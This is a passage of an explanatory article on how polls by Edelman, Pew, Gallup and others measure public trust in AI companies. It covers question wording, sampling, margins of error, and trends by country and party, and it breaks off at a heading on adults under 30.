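# Public trust in AI companies in the Edelman Trust Barometer and other polls

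## What polls about trust in AI companies measure

Polls differ widely on how much Americans trust AI companies, the firms that develop artificial intelligence, mostly because the pollsters ask different questions. Edelman (2024) found that 35 percent of Americans trust AI companies. In the same year, 23 percent told Gallup that they trust businesses to use AI responsibly, according to Bentley-Gallup (2025), and only 8 percent told the Pew Research Center that they had a high degree of confidence in how American companies handle AI. Changes in opinion explain little of the gap, since Pew got 8 percent again when it repeated its question in February 2026 (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026).

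Four organisations supply most of the figures. The first, Edelman, is a public relations firm. Richard Edelman, whose father founded it, began the Edelman Trust Barometer after the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle, with a survey of 1,300 "thought leaders" in five countries. *Trust has become the crisis CEOs can't ignore at Davos* (Brady, 2026) reports that the yearly survey now covers about 34,000 people in 28 countries. The second, Pew Research Center, describes itself in its *Methodology* (2021) as a nonpartisan "fact tank" that does no advocacy. Its *Methods 101* (2018) names its parent organisation, The Pew Charitable Trusts, as its main funder.

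The polling company Gallup works with Bentley University on a yearly survey of how Americans see business. Gallup's *Research Hub* (2026) lists a sample of 3,270 adults for the latest round, in May 2026. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, commissions polls about AI policy. Edelman sells advice on reputation and the institute argues for policies, so both have an interest in the subject. Their numbers may still be sound, but the exact wording of their questions deserves a closer look.

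### How the questions differ

Polls on this subject ask about different groups of companies. Edelman asks about businesses in the AI sector, meaning AI companies. Gallup asks about businesses of every kind. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) gives Gallup's question as "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?", and a respondent may well think of a bank or an employer. Pew asks about "U.S. companies" and their ability "to develop and use" AI responsibly, which covers both AI companies and businesses that use AI. Pew's own guide, *Writing Survey Questions*, advises against asking about two things in one question because the answers are hard to interpret, and this question has some of that problem. Someone who trusts the maker of ChatGPT but not their health insurer cannot express both views in one answer.

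Other polls rate people or brands. In November 2026, the online pollster YouGov asked Americans about company leaders in *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026). The market research company Morning Consult asked about one AI brand at a time for *The AI Trust Report* (2026). The choice of subject affects the results. On the same nine-point scale, 61 percent of Americans in Edelman's poll trusted companies in the technology sector, 35 percent trusted AI companies, and 30 percent trusted AI technology itself.

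Pollsters also differ in what they ask people to trust the companies to do. Edelman's phrase is "do what is right", which does not mention AI and leaves respondents to decide what is right. Pew and Gallup both use the word "responsibly". Questions about whether technology companies can regulate themselves are a harder test, because people may think a company is competent and still want someone outside to check its work. *What does the public think about AI*, a review of polls from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found only "low to middling trust" in self-governance by technology companies.

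To report trust as a single percentage, a pollster has to decide which answers count as trust. Edelman counts the top four points on its nine-point scale and calls the result, the top-four-box score, "percent trust", so a person who picks the middle does not count as trusting. Gallup counts "a lot" and "some". Pew offers "a great deal", "quite a bit", "some", "not too much" and "none". In February 2026, 8 percent chose one of Pew's top two answers, and including "some" raises the total to 33 percent. The larger figure is not far from the 27 percent in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), although the scales do not match exactly, because "some" is the middle answer on Pew's list and the second most trusting on Gallup's.

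Some pollsters let people decline to judge. Pew offers "not sure" as an answer, and 6 percent chose it in 2026. In the 2025 Bentley-Gallup results, 31 percent had some or a lot of trust and 69 percent had little or none. Those shares add up to 100 percent, so every reply Gallup counted was in one of those two groups.

A neutral middle answer can draw many more people than "not sure" does. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys of attitudes to AI in general. Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52 percent did, while 39 percent said it does more harm and 9 percent said more good. Quinnipiac University asked people to choose between more harm and more good, and 55 percent chose more harm and 34 percent more good. The format greatly changed the size of both groups, but pessimists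 outnumbered optimists in both surveys.

Earlier questions can also affect the answers to later ones. In December 2008, Pew Research Center found that 78 percent of Americans were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, but the figure was 88 percent among people who had just rated President Bush's performance. To guard against this kind of effect, Pew's AI survey randomises whether people first rate the government's ability to regulate AI or companies' ability to handle it responsibly.

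### Who answers

Pew and Gallup question members of probability panels, which are standing groups of respondents recruited by random sampling. Pew's American Trends Panel has roughly 10,000 members. Pew picks homes at random from the Postal Service's list of addresses and invites the adult with the next birthday in each household, according to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel*. Nobody can volunteer, and nearly every US adult has a chance of selection. Members without internet access can answer by telephone. Gallup recruits by dialling random telephone numbers and sampling addresses, according to PR Newswire's *public desire for businesses to speak out hits new low* (2024).

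An opt-in sample consists of people who signed up for online surveys. It is cheaper and faster, but the pollster cannot know how likely any given person was to join. Roser left all such polls out of the comparison and gave an example of the errors they can produce. In one opt-in poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth; when Pew put the same question to its probability panel, 3 percent did. This 17-point gap is an extreme case, and not every opt-in figure is off by that much. The question measured a very rare belief among young people, where even a small number of careless or insincere replies can greatly distort the result.

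Both kinds of sample need weighting, which makes some people's replies count more than others'. If young men are 10 percent of the adult population but only 5 percent of a sample, the pollster counts each of their replies twice. Pew starts from each member's chance of selection and then adjusts the sample to known figures for the population.

Weighting can correct only for traits that the pollster has measured. People who enjoy taking online surveys may also be more at ease with technology companies. If so, an opt-in poll would overstate trust in AI companies even after weighting by age and education. Random recruitment reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because many of the people Pew and Gallup invite never join their panels.

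In a split sample, the pollster asks a question of only a random part of the respondents. This keeps questionnaires short and lets the pollster test the effect of wording. In January 2002, Pew Research Center asked half of a sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic policy or foreign policy, and 52 percent said domestic policy. When the question for the other half said "the war on terrorism" instead of "foreign policy", 33 percent said domestic policy. Respondents were assigned to the two versions at random, so the difference came from the wording. Comparing an Edelman figure with a Pew figure can't isolate the effect of wording, because the samples, dates and scales also differ.

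### The margin of error

The margin of error is the range around a result within which chance in sampling would usually keep it. At 95 percent confidence, the formula for a simple random sample is

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of respondents who gave an answer and n is the number of respondents. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the result of a random sample and the true share. About 95 percent of random samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the truth.

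The margin is widest at p = 0.5. With n = 1,000, the standard error is √(0.25/1,000) = 0.0158, and the margin is 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points either way. With n = 5,000, the standard error falls to 0.0071 and the margin to 1.4 points. Five times as many interviews cut the margin by only a little more than half. Splitting a sample widens the margin. Edelman puts its question about AI companies to one-fifth of its respondents, so in a sample of 1,000, only 200 people are asked and the margin is 6.9 points.

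Published margins of error are usually wider than the formula gives, because weighting makes a sample less precise. Statisticians call this loss of precision the design effect. Pew reports a margin of 1.6 points for its 5,119 respondents of February 2026, where the formula gives 1.4. Bentley-Gallup reports 2.8 points for 3,007 respondents, where the formula gives 1.8, so its weighted sample was about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,200 people.

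The formula assumes random selection, which opt-in polls don't use. For an online survey on AI that Just Capital (2026) commissioned, the Harris Poll instead reported a Bayesian credible interval, a range that depends on the assumptions of a statistical model.

Even a correct margin of error covers only chance. It leaves out bias from who joins a panel and the effect of wording, which came to 19 points in the Bush experiment. It also leaves out acquiescence bias, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them. Pew Research Center notes that this tendency is stronger among less educated and less informed respondents, and recommends asking people to choose between two opposing statements instead. The scholarly paper *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* reports the finding in its title. In a poll about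 AI companies, the statement "AI companies cannot be trusted" would draw some extra agreement and exaggerate distrust, while the opposite statement would exaggerate trust, and a larger sample would not correct either error.

### An early survey, from 2018

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports a survey that asked Americans how much confidence they had in named bodies "to develop AI in the best interests of the public". YouGov ran the survey online in June 2018. It interviewed 2,387 members of its panel, kept 2,000 who resembled the adult population in gender, age, race and education, and weighted their responses, partly by how they had voted in 2016.

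Each respondent rated five bodies picked at random from a list of 15. About 670 people therefore rated each one, which gives a margin of error of roughly 3.8 points by the simple formula. The possible answers were "a great deal of confidence", "a fair amount", "not too much", "no confidence" and "I don't know".

Forty-four percent of respondents chose one of the top two answers for technology companies, slightly fewer than for university researchers (50 percent) and the US military (49 percent). Excluding the 12 percent who said they did not know, the companies' share would have been about half. On a second question, about managing the development and use of AI, technology companies got 41 percent and the federal government 26 percent. Chance could easily produce the three-point difference between the companies' two results, but not their 15-point lead over the government.

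People also had less confidence in each of the big companies listed than in "tech companies" as a group to manage AI. Facebook scored lowest on both questions, and more than four in ten respondents had no confidence in it to develop AI. The survey took place weeks after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data. But Zhang and Dafoe had already found unusually low confidence in Facebook in a pilot survey in July 2017.

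Zhang and Dafoe also checked whether people who trusted the companies were more in favour of developing AI, and found no link. Research on genetically modified food had linked trust in institutions to acceptance of the technology. Zhang and Dafoe had not planned their analysis in advance and call it exploratory, so it is weak evidence, but still a reason not to treat distrust of AI companies as opposition to AI. They also noted that their question covered only one part of trust, whether an organisation would serve the public interest, and left out competence, transparency and honesty.

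Pew asked comparable questions in 2024 and 2026, and Gallup has done so every year since 2023, so each series can show change over time. The 44 percent figure from 2018 cannot be the starting point for either series, because it came from an opt-in sample, covered only technology companies, and included people who had "a fair amount" of confidence, an answer that neither Pew nor Gallup offers.

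## The Edelman Trust Barometer since 2019

Edelman asks one-fifth of its sample how much they trust businesses in several "specific sectors within the technology industry", including AI, to do what is right. In the 2024 edition, AI companies ranked third of five. Across 28 countries, 69 percent of respondents trusted app developers, 61 percent semiconductor companies, 55 percent AI companies, 51 percent self-driving vehicle companies and 50 percent virtual reality companies.

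Edelman labels an average of 60 or more "trust", 50 to 59 "neutral" and anything lower "distrust". People who pick the midpoint of the nine-point scale count as not trusting, so a country can be labeled "distrust" even if more of its people trust AI companies than distrust them. Edelman also wrote in 2024 that AI companies were "not trusted" in 16 of 28 countries, but in five of those 16, at least half of respondents trusted them.

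### The fall from 2019 to 2024

Edelman's chart of trust in AI companies labels six years but has only five values on each line. The missing year is 2020, which is blank for every country in a table in Edelman's *Insights for the Tech Sector* (2024). The averages also depend on which countries they include, and Edelman has published three versions of them.

| Edition | 22 countries | 24 countries | 28 countries | United States |
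|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 61 | 62 | – | 50 |
| 2021 | 56 | 57 | – | 45 |
| 2022 | 57 | 58 | – | 41 |
| 2023 | 53 | 54 | 56 | 43 |
| 2024 | 53 | 54 | 55 | 35 |
| 2025 | – | – | 56 | – |

*Percent who trust AI companies. Edelman gives the 28-country figure for 2023 only indirectly, as a one-point change.*

The American figures come from small samples. Edelman surveyed 32,000 people in 28 countries for the 2024 edition, according to the World Economic Forum (2024), or about 1,150 per country. One-fifth of that is 230 people, so the simple formula gives a margin of error of about 6 points for the 35 percent figure. If as many Americans answered in 2019, the margin for the difference between the two years is the square root of 6.5² + 6.2², or about 9 points. The 15-point fall exceeds that margin and is more than chance would usually produce. The latest drop, from 43 to 35 percent, is 8 points,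 with a margin of about 9, and could be chance.

Edelman does not state how many Americans answered in 2019, but judging by its significance tests, the groups that year were probably about as large as those in 2024. At the stricter 99 percent confidence level that Edelman uses, two groups of 230 would have to differ by nearly 12 points for the difference to be significant. In Edelman's table, the falls of 15 points in the United States and 12 points in France were significant. The fall of 12 points in Germany was not (the unrounded numbers must differ slightly), and neither was any smaller fall in a single country.

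The 22-country average, based on about 5,000 respondents a year, fell by 8 points, give or take 2. It had already reached 53 in the 2023 edition. Edelman interviewed people for the 2024 edition in November 2023. If the 2023 edition kept to the same calendar, nearly all of its interviews took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Edelman titled one version of its chart "As AI Innovation Speeds Up, Trust in AI Companies Declines", but the international average did not change in ChatGPT's first year.

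In the United States, part of the fall probably reflects a wider loss of trust in technology companies. According to a summary of Edelman's *Insights for the Tech Sector* (2024), American and British trust in the technology industry fell from around 70 percent to about 60 percent in the five years to 2024. The summary also reports that trust in AI fell faster than trust in technology overall. That is true of the international averages, but Edelman's data have a margin of error of 9 points, so they can't show whether Americans' trust in AI companies fell by more than the 10 points lost by the technology industry.

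### The 2025 and 2026 editions

In 2025, 56 percent of respondents in 28 countries trusted AI companies, one point more than the year before, according to Edelman's *Trust and the Crisis of Grievance* (2025). This is three points above the last figure in the 22-country series, 53 percent, but two of those points come from the change of countries and the other is within the margin of error.

The 2025 technology report has no country figures for AI companies, and Edelman's 2026 global report, *Trust Amid Insularity*, does not cover AI companies. The 35 percent that people still quote for the United States therefore reflects opinion in November 2023.

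Edelman did share some 2026 results with the news site Semafor. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reported that trust in technology companies had fallen three points worldwide, which would bring it from 76 to about 73 percent. Trust in technology companies was around 30 points lower in the United States than in China, and the gap was wider for AI companies. Jones gave no percentages for AI companies, so the article can't be used to extend the series either. Trust also fell in nearly every other industry that year, which makes a cause specific to AI less likely.

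### Trust in companies and trust in the technology

Edelman separately asks half its sample how much they trust AI itself, so far more people answer this question. In the United States, 30 percent trusted AI in the 2024 edition and 32 percent in 2025.

Edelman repeated the question in October 2025 in a flash poll, a short extra survey of about 1,000 people in each of five countries. According to Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), 32 percent of Americans trusted AI, as did 36 percent of Britons, 39 percent of Germans, 67 percent of Brazilians and 87 percent of Chinese respondents. American trust had barely changed in two years, while Edelman reported rises of 10 points in Britain and 14 in Brazil since November 2023.

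The Chinese figures are a reason for caution about these comparisons. Edelman reported that trust in China had risen 9 points since November 2023, from 78 to 87 percent. *The AI Trust Imperative* (Westcott, 2025) put it at 72 percent in the 2025 edition, which came between those two surveys. Trust would have had to fall by 6 points and then climb by 15 within about a year, and sampling error is far too small to explain that climb. Chinese opinion may really have swung that much, but the flash poll was a separate survey almost entirely about AI, and people may answer differently after a series of questions on one subject.

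The flash poll had no question about AI companies. Its closest question was whom people trust to tell the truth about generative AI. Among Americans, 27 percent trusted chief executives to do so, compared with 53 percent for scientists or AI researchers and 71 percent for friends and family. Half of American employees trusted their own chief executive on the subject. The question covered chief executives of all kinds of companies, so the 27 percent figure cannot replace a new figure on AI companies.

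Journalists have confused trust in AI companies with trust in AI technology. In March 2024, Axios' *Public trust in AI is sinking across the board* correctly reported that American trust in AI companies had fallen to 35 percent. It then gave trust in those companies by party as 38 percent for Democrats, 25 percent for independents and 24 percent for Republicans, but on Edelman's slide those numbers are for trust in AI technology, where the national figure was 30 percent. The party figures could average 35 percent only if more than three-quarters of the sample were Democrats.

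These Edelman reports do not break down trust in AI companies by party. In 2024, 66 percent of Democrats, 62 percent of independents and 55 percent of Republicans trusted technology companies in general. A year later, the gap between Democrats and Republicans in trust of AI technology had nearly closed. Trust rose by 10 points to 34 percent among Republicans, stayed at 38 percent among Democrats and slipped to 23 percent among independents. If the three groups are about equal in size, each has fewer than 200 people, and a 10-point change is barely statistically significant.

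### Differences between countries

People in developing countries are much more accepting of AI than people in developed countries. In 2024, 40 percent of respondents in developing countries embraced its growing use and 25 percent rejected it, compared with 21 percent and 45 percent in developed countries. The difference is less consistent for trust in AI companies.

| Country | AI companies, 2019 | AI companies, 2024 | Change | Institutions in general, 2024 |
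|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 87 | 86 | −1 | 79 |
| India | 79 | 78 | −1 | 76 |
| United Arab Emirates | 74 | 76 | +2 | 74 |
| South Korea | 69 | 69 | 0 | 43 |
| Brazil | 74 | 57 | −17 | 53 |
| Japan | 56 | 52 | −4 | 39 |
| Spain | 63 | 44 | −19 | 46 |
| United States | 50 | 35 | −15 | 46 |
| Germany | 46 | 34 | −12 | 45 |
| United Kingdom | 48 | 33 | −15 | 39 |
| Canada | 52 | 31 | −21 | 53 |
| Ireland | 38 | 30 | −8 | 47 |

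*Percent trust in selected countries. The last column is Edelman's Trust Index, the average for business, government, media and non-governmental organisations.*

Canada, Ireland, Britain and Germany all had slightly lower trust scores than the United States in 2024, and Canadian trust fell furthest. National wealth does not predict the trend well. Trust fell by 17 points in Brazil and by 14 each in Argentina and Colombia, all of which Edelman counts as developing, and held steady in South Korea, which it counts as developed. All ten countries with a statistically significant fall are in Europe or the Americas.

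Some of the gap has little to do with AI. Chinese respondents give high scores to almost everything. In the 2026 edition, an average of 73 percent of them trusted foreign companies, while 60 percent of Americans trusted American ones. In 2024, China's lead over the United States was 33 points for institutions in general and 51 points for AI companies, so a general readiness to express trust could account for well over half of the gap in trust in AI companies. It can't explain the results in South Korea, where people had little trust in institutions but a lot in AI companies, or in Canada, where the reverse was true.

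Other surveys show a similar geographic pattern, though none uses Edelman's question. The polling company Ipsos asked people whether they trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The United States came last at 31 percent, compared with an average of 54 percent, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of AI data. The figure was 76 percent in Indonesia and 81 percent in Singapore. Singapore is rich, so this result also fits a regional divide better than one between rich and poor countries. Morning Consult's brand ratings likewise show distrust mainly in developed English-speaking countries.

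The consultancy KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed people in 47 countries about AI in general for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In the United States, 41 percent of respondents were willing to trust AI, which is higher than Edelman's 32 percent.

The two surveys seem to conflict on acceptance of AI, mostly because of how Edelman labels its answers. KPMG and the University of Melbourne found that 54 percent of Americans accept or approve of AI, while Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025) reports that 54 percent reject its growing use and 19 percent embrace it. Edelman's scale runs from "resistant" and "hesitant" through "comfortable" to "enthusiastic" and "passionate". Edelman counts the hesitant as rejecting AI and leaves the comfortable out of both groups. Adding the remaining 27 percent to the 19 percent who embrace AI gives 46 percent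 who are at least comfortable with it, which is much closer to the other survey's figure.

### Edelman's explanation of the resistance

In 2024, Edelman asked people who were less than enthusiastic about AI to choose their reasons from a list, allowing multiple answers.

| AI … | 28 countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| could compromise my privacy | 39 | 52 |
| may devalue what it means to be human | 36 | 38 |
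| could be harmful to people | 35 | 57 |
| could be harmful to society | 35 | 61 |
| is not adequately tested and evaluated | 35 | 54 |
| is happening too fast | 32 | 35 |
| will worsen societal inequalities | 27 | 33 |
| could threaten my job security | 22 | 19 |

*Percent of those less than enthusiastic about AI who chose each reason.*

Edelman concluded that job loss was "not a main driver" of resistance, but the survey's wording weakens that conclusion because the item covers only "my job security". A retired person, or a plumber who worries about office workers, would have no reason to choose it. They could choose harm to society instead, and some respondents who did may have had unemployment in mind. The poll is better evidence on privacy and testing, each of which was chosen by more than half of the unenthusiastic Americans. In the 2025 flash poll, 70 percent of Americans who rarely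 or never used AI gave worries about their data or distrust of the technology as a reason.

Jobs have since become more prominent in Edelman's account. In the 2025 edition, 59 percent of employees worried about losing their jobs to automation, six points more than in 2021. Respondents to the flash poll had to choose between two predictions, and 65 percent of low-income Americans, compared with 47 percent of high-income Americans, expected that "people like me" would be left behind by generative AI and see no real advantages. Seventy percent of Americans also thought it more likely that business leaders would not be fully honest with employees about job cuts. Writing about the poll in Fortune (2025), Richard Edelman said that trust in AI depends on what companies do, "from training to job transformation".

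Edelman (2026) reported in October that 77 percent of employees worry about losing their jobs, up four points from August 2024. That question covers automation, offshoring, insufficient training and tariffs together, so it cannot show how much of the worry is about AI.

In 2024, Edelman advised companies to explain the benefits of AI, but its American results only partly support this advice. Among Americans who were unenthusiastic about AI, 49 percent said they would be more positive if they saw benefits for society, 49 percent if they trusted business to test AI thoroughly, and 48 percent if the pace were slower. Understanding AI better ranked seventh of eight options, at 38 percent. Companies can show benefits partly through communication, but testing and pace depend on how they develop their products.

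### Criticism of the Barometer

Edelman's commercial interest in the subject is the most obvious reason to distrust its survey, and the firm openly links the survey to its sales. Westcott, who chairs Edelman's technology practice, ends an essay on the 2025 results by asking what they mean for the reader's business and inviting readers to "get in touch". A firm that sells help with trust benefits when trust appears scarce, and also when better communication appears to be the solution. Edelman still has little reason to falsify a percentage, and it publishes the wording and scale of each question, so outsiders can correct the headlines. Its commercial interest is more likely to influence which results it puts in a title and what advice it draws from them.

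A second criticism concerns answers from authoritarian countries. Jones called the rise in Chinese trust in technology companies a symptom of tight control over information and a limited free press. Richard Edelman acknowledged the pattern in an anniversary essay for Fortune (2025), writing that single-party states "fare better" because media and government enjoy higher trust there. This explanation repeats the survey's result and does not show whether people feel free to answer honestly. The firm also leaves out some questions in such countries. In 2024 it did not ask people in China or Saudi Arabia whether they trust government leaders to tell the truth about new technologies. The question about AI companies is less sensitive, but respondents in China may not distinguish sharply between the state and the country's large technology companies. This criticism does not apply to the American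 series or to the fall in trust in Europe and the Americas.

Edelman surveys people online, which is a weakness in every country. It describes the data as representative of each country's population by age, gender and region, and also by race or ethnicity in the United States and Britain. It does not mention income or education. In 2025, 55 percent of high-income respondents trusted AI technology, compared with 44 percent of those with low incomes. In countries where many poor people are offline, an online survey will miss some of the least trusting people, so it probably overstates trust more in India or Nigeria than in Germany, and exaggerates the gap between developing and developed countries. The bias matters less for changes over time within one country, provided that Edelman recruits respondents the same way each year.

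Translation adds some noise. In 2023, Edelman's Malay questionnaire used a word closer to "believe" than to "trust" in its questions about industries, and Edelman changed the word in 2024. Such problems can shift a single country's score by a few points, but they cannot explain why trust in AI companies fell in the United States, Britain, Ireland, Canada and Australia, where most or all respondents answer in English.

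## Pew and Gallup surveys of Americans

Edelman's latest American figure for trust in AI companies dates from November 2023. Pew and Gallup have both asked about companies and AI since then, though neither asks about AI companies alone. Both use probability panels, which give them better samples than Edelman's.

### Pew's question about companies

Pew asked 5,410 members of its American Trends Panel in August 2024 and 5,119 in February 2026 how much confidence they had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". Both times it also asked about confidence in the US government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively".

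| Answer | Companies, 2024 | Companies, 2026 | Government, 2024 | Government, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Quite a bit | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Some | 24 | 25 | 22 | 20 |
| Not too much | 39 | 38 | 41 | 41 |
| None | 20 | 21 | 21 | 26 |
| Not sure | 8 | 6 | 9 | 7 |

*Percent of US adults. No more than 1 percent gave no answer.*

Journalists can report the 2026 result for companies as 8 percent confident, 33 percent with at least some confidence, or 59 percent with little or none, depending on how they treat the quarter of Americans who answered "some". Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) uses the 59 percent figure.

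That figure was also 59 percent in 2024, and the share giving each answer about companies changed by no more than two points. If the 2024 survey had about the same margin of error as the 2026 one, 1.6 points, the margin for a change between them is √(1.6² + 1.6²), or 2.3 points. So the two surveys rule out a large change in the national figure over those 18 months, but not a small one.

Americans' confidence in AI companies did not grow in the same period, even though they became more familiar with AI. The share who use chatbots rose from 33 to 49 percent, although Pew changed that question slightly, and the share who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 40 to 48 percent.

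People may also have had different things in mind when they answered. Until 2026, Pew Research Center described AI to respondents as something that learns human tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. It then dropped that definition and asked what kind of AI first came to mind. The most common answer was chatbots, at 29 percent, and only 1 percent named technology companies. Many respondents probably judge "U.S. companies" without picturing any particular AI developer.

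### Confidence in the government

The share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 62 to 67 percent, a larger change than chance would usually produce. The share with no confidence rose from 21 to 26 percent, which accounts for the whole increase.

Americans who distrust companies do not necessarily trust regulators. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, described the problem in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours by asking, "Who's supposed to do it then?" In 2026, 59 percent of Americans lacked confidence in companies and 67 percent lacked confidence in the government. Pew asked the same people both questions, and the two shares add up to 126 percent, so at least 26 percent must have lacked confidence in both. The figure could be as high as 59 percent.

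*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that about six in ten Americans in the 2024 survey were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. People who want stricter rules can still doubt that the current government will write good ones.

Pew asked about effectiveness for the government and responsibility for companies, so the eight-point difference between the results is only a rough comparison of trust in the two. Gallup's comparison is cleaner because it asked whether people trusted each to act in society's best interest. Gallup (2025) reported that 43 percent trusted businesses to do so and 31 percent trusted the federal government. A year later, 74 percent did not trust the federal government, up from 69 percent, according to Bentley University. Gallup's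 question does not mention AI, so some of the lost confidence in AI regulation probably comes from a wider loss of trust in the federal government.

### Opposite shifts by party

Pew's unchanged national figure for companies hides two shifts that cancel each other out.

| Little or no confidence in | 2024 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies: Republicans | 60 | 53 | −7 |
| Companies: Democrats | 59 | 65 | +6 |
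| Government: Republicans | 70 | 61 | −9 |
| Government: Democrats | 54 | 74 | +20 |

*Percent. Pew counts independents with the party they lean towards.*

With those independents included, Republicans make up 46 percent of Pew's respondents and Democrats 49 percent, so a seven-point fall in one group and a six-point rise in the other barely change the total. All four changes exceed the margin of error for a change within one party, which is a little over three points. Republicans and Democrats agreed about companies in 2024 but were 12 points apart by 2026.

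The change of president is the obvious explanation for the reversal on government. Pew conducted its first survey before the 2024 election, under a Democratic administration, and its second under a Republican one. The Next Web (2026) cites a separate Pew survey from March 2025, in which 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI. The question was not identical, but the results suggest the parties had switched places within about two months of President Trump's return to office.

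The president's party may also have affected opinions of companies. Axios (2026), reporting on a Gallup poll of 1,016 adults in December 2025, noted that Democrats feel more threatened by big business when a Republican is president. If that pattern explains the shift in Pew's data, Democrats' confidence could recover under a Democratic president without any change in how companies handle AI. Two surveys are too few to tell. The Gallup poll also found that 40 percent of independents, whose views on this question usually change little, saw big business as the top threat, up from 26 percent in 2016.

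### The public and AI experts

Between August and October 2024, Pew also surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. Its researchers compiled a list of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, looked up their email addresses and invited them to take an online survey.

The experts trusted companies hardly more than the public did. Fifty-five percent of experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 59 percent of the public. Fifty-three percent of experts and 62 percent of the public had little or no confidence in government to regulate AI. But experts were far more positive about AI itself, with 47 percent more excited than concerned about its growing use in daily life, compared with 11 percent of the public. Ignorance of the technology therefore can't be the main reason for the public's low confidence in companies.

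Sixty percent of experts at universities lacked confidence in companies, compared with 39 percent of those in private business. Both groups had similar confidence in the government, so university experts are not simply more sceptical of institutions in general. Industry experts may know that companies take more care than outsiders think, or they may be reluctant to think badly of their own employers.

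The 55 percent figure depends on how many people from each kind of workplace answered. A sample split evenly between universities and business would have given about 50 percent. Pew had no reliable population figures for weighting the AI experts' responses, and it says the results represent only the experts who responded.

Americans with a negative view of AI also tend to distrust the businesses that use it. In Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 55 percent of people who thought AI does more harm than good had no trust at all in businesses to use it responsibly, compared with 16 percent of those who thought it does more good. Trust varied less with knowledge of AI. Nearly seven in ten Americans who said they were extremely knowledgeable about AI had little or no trust in businesses to use it responsibly, compared with 77 percent of all adults.

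### Gallup's yearly series

Gallup has asked people every spring since 2023 how much they trust businesses to use AI responsibly. They can answer "a lot", "some", "not much" or "not at all". Bentley-Gallup (2023) reported the first result.

| Year | Respondents | Margin of error | A lot or some | Not much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5,458 | 1.8 | 21 | 41 | 38 |
| 2024 | 5,835 | 2.1 | 23 | 44 | 33 |
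| 2025 | 3,007 | 2.8 | 31 | 41 | 28 |
| 2026 | 3,270 | – | 27 | – | – |

*Percent of US adults. The "not much" figure for 2025 is the remainder after the other answers.*

Gallup counted 21 percent of Americans as trusting in 2023, but 19 percent had only "some" trust, according to the Observer-Reporter's *Study finds 75% of U.S. adults expect job pool to shrink*. That leaves about 2 percent with "a lot", the same share that gives Pew's most positive answer. As trust later rose, the share answering "not at all" fell from 38 percent in 2023 to 28 percent in 2025.

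Whether the four-point fall in 2026 exceeds sampling error is a close call. Gallup's published margins apply to results near 50 percent. For the 31 percent in 2025, the margin is 2.8 × √(0.31 × 0.69)/0.5, or 2.6 points. If weighting cost the 2026 sample as much precision as the 2025 one, the margin for 27 percent is 2.4 points. The margin for the change is then

√(2.6² + 2.4²) ≈ 3.5 points.

A 4-point fall just exceeds the margin of error. But Gallup rounds its results, so the unrounded fall could be from 3 to 5 points, and a 3-point fall would be within the margin. The decline is probably real. It is certainly small, and Gallup calls it "not a large decline".

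The evidence for the earlier rise is much stronger. Trust went up by 8 points between 2024 and 2025, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The 2-point rise the year before could be chance, so the data may show one large jump rather than the "two years of gradual improvement" Gallup describes. Trust in 2026 is still higher than in 2023 by more than sampling error.

In Bentley University's *More Americans trust businesses to use AI*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa called the 2025 result a "50% increase in public trust", meaning a rise of 10 points from 21 percent. He and a colleague, Mareike Möhlmann, suggested that people were gaining trust by using AI themselves. The next year's results count against that explanation. Using a slightly reworded question, Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of Americans who use ChatGPT rose from 34 percent in early 2025 to 44 percent in February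 2026, yet trust in businesses fell between Gallup's May 2025 and May 2026 surveys.

Opinions of business in general may explain more of the change in trust in how businesses use AI. The share of Americans who believe businesses have a positive effect on people's lives rose from 55 percent in 2022 to 65 percent in 2025, then fell to 61 percent in 2026, according to Gallup (2026). Trust in how businesses use AI also rose and then fell by four points. If people are annoyed with businesses over prices, they may also report less trust in how businesses use AI.

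The question covers businesses of every kind, so the series is weak evidence about trust in AI developers. In the same survey, 85 percent of Americans were concerned about AI in hiring decisions in 2024, and 49 percent had a negative view of companies using AI to create advertisements in 2026. A person could object to both uses and still trust the companies that developed the AI.

Americans still trust businesses less with AI than they do in general. In 2026, 41 percent trusted businesses to act in society's best interest, but 27 percent trusted them to use AI responsibly. When Gallup asked in 2024 which steps would most reduce people's concerns, 57 percent included transparency about how businesses use AI, and no other option drew more than 34 percent.

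### Adults under 30

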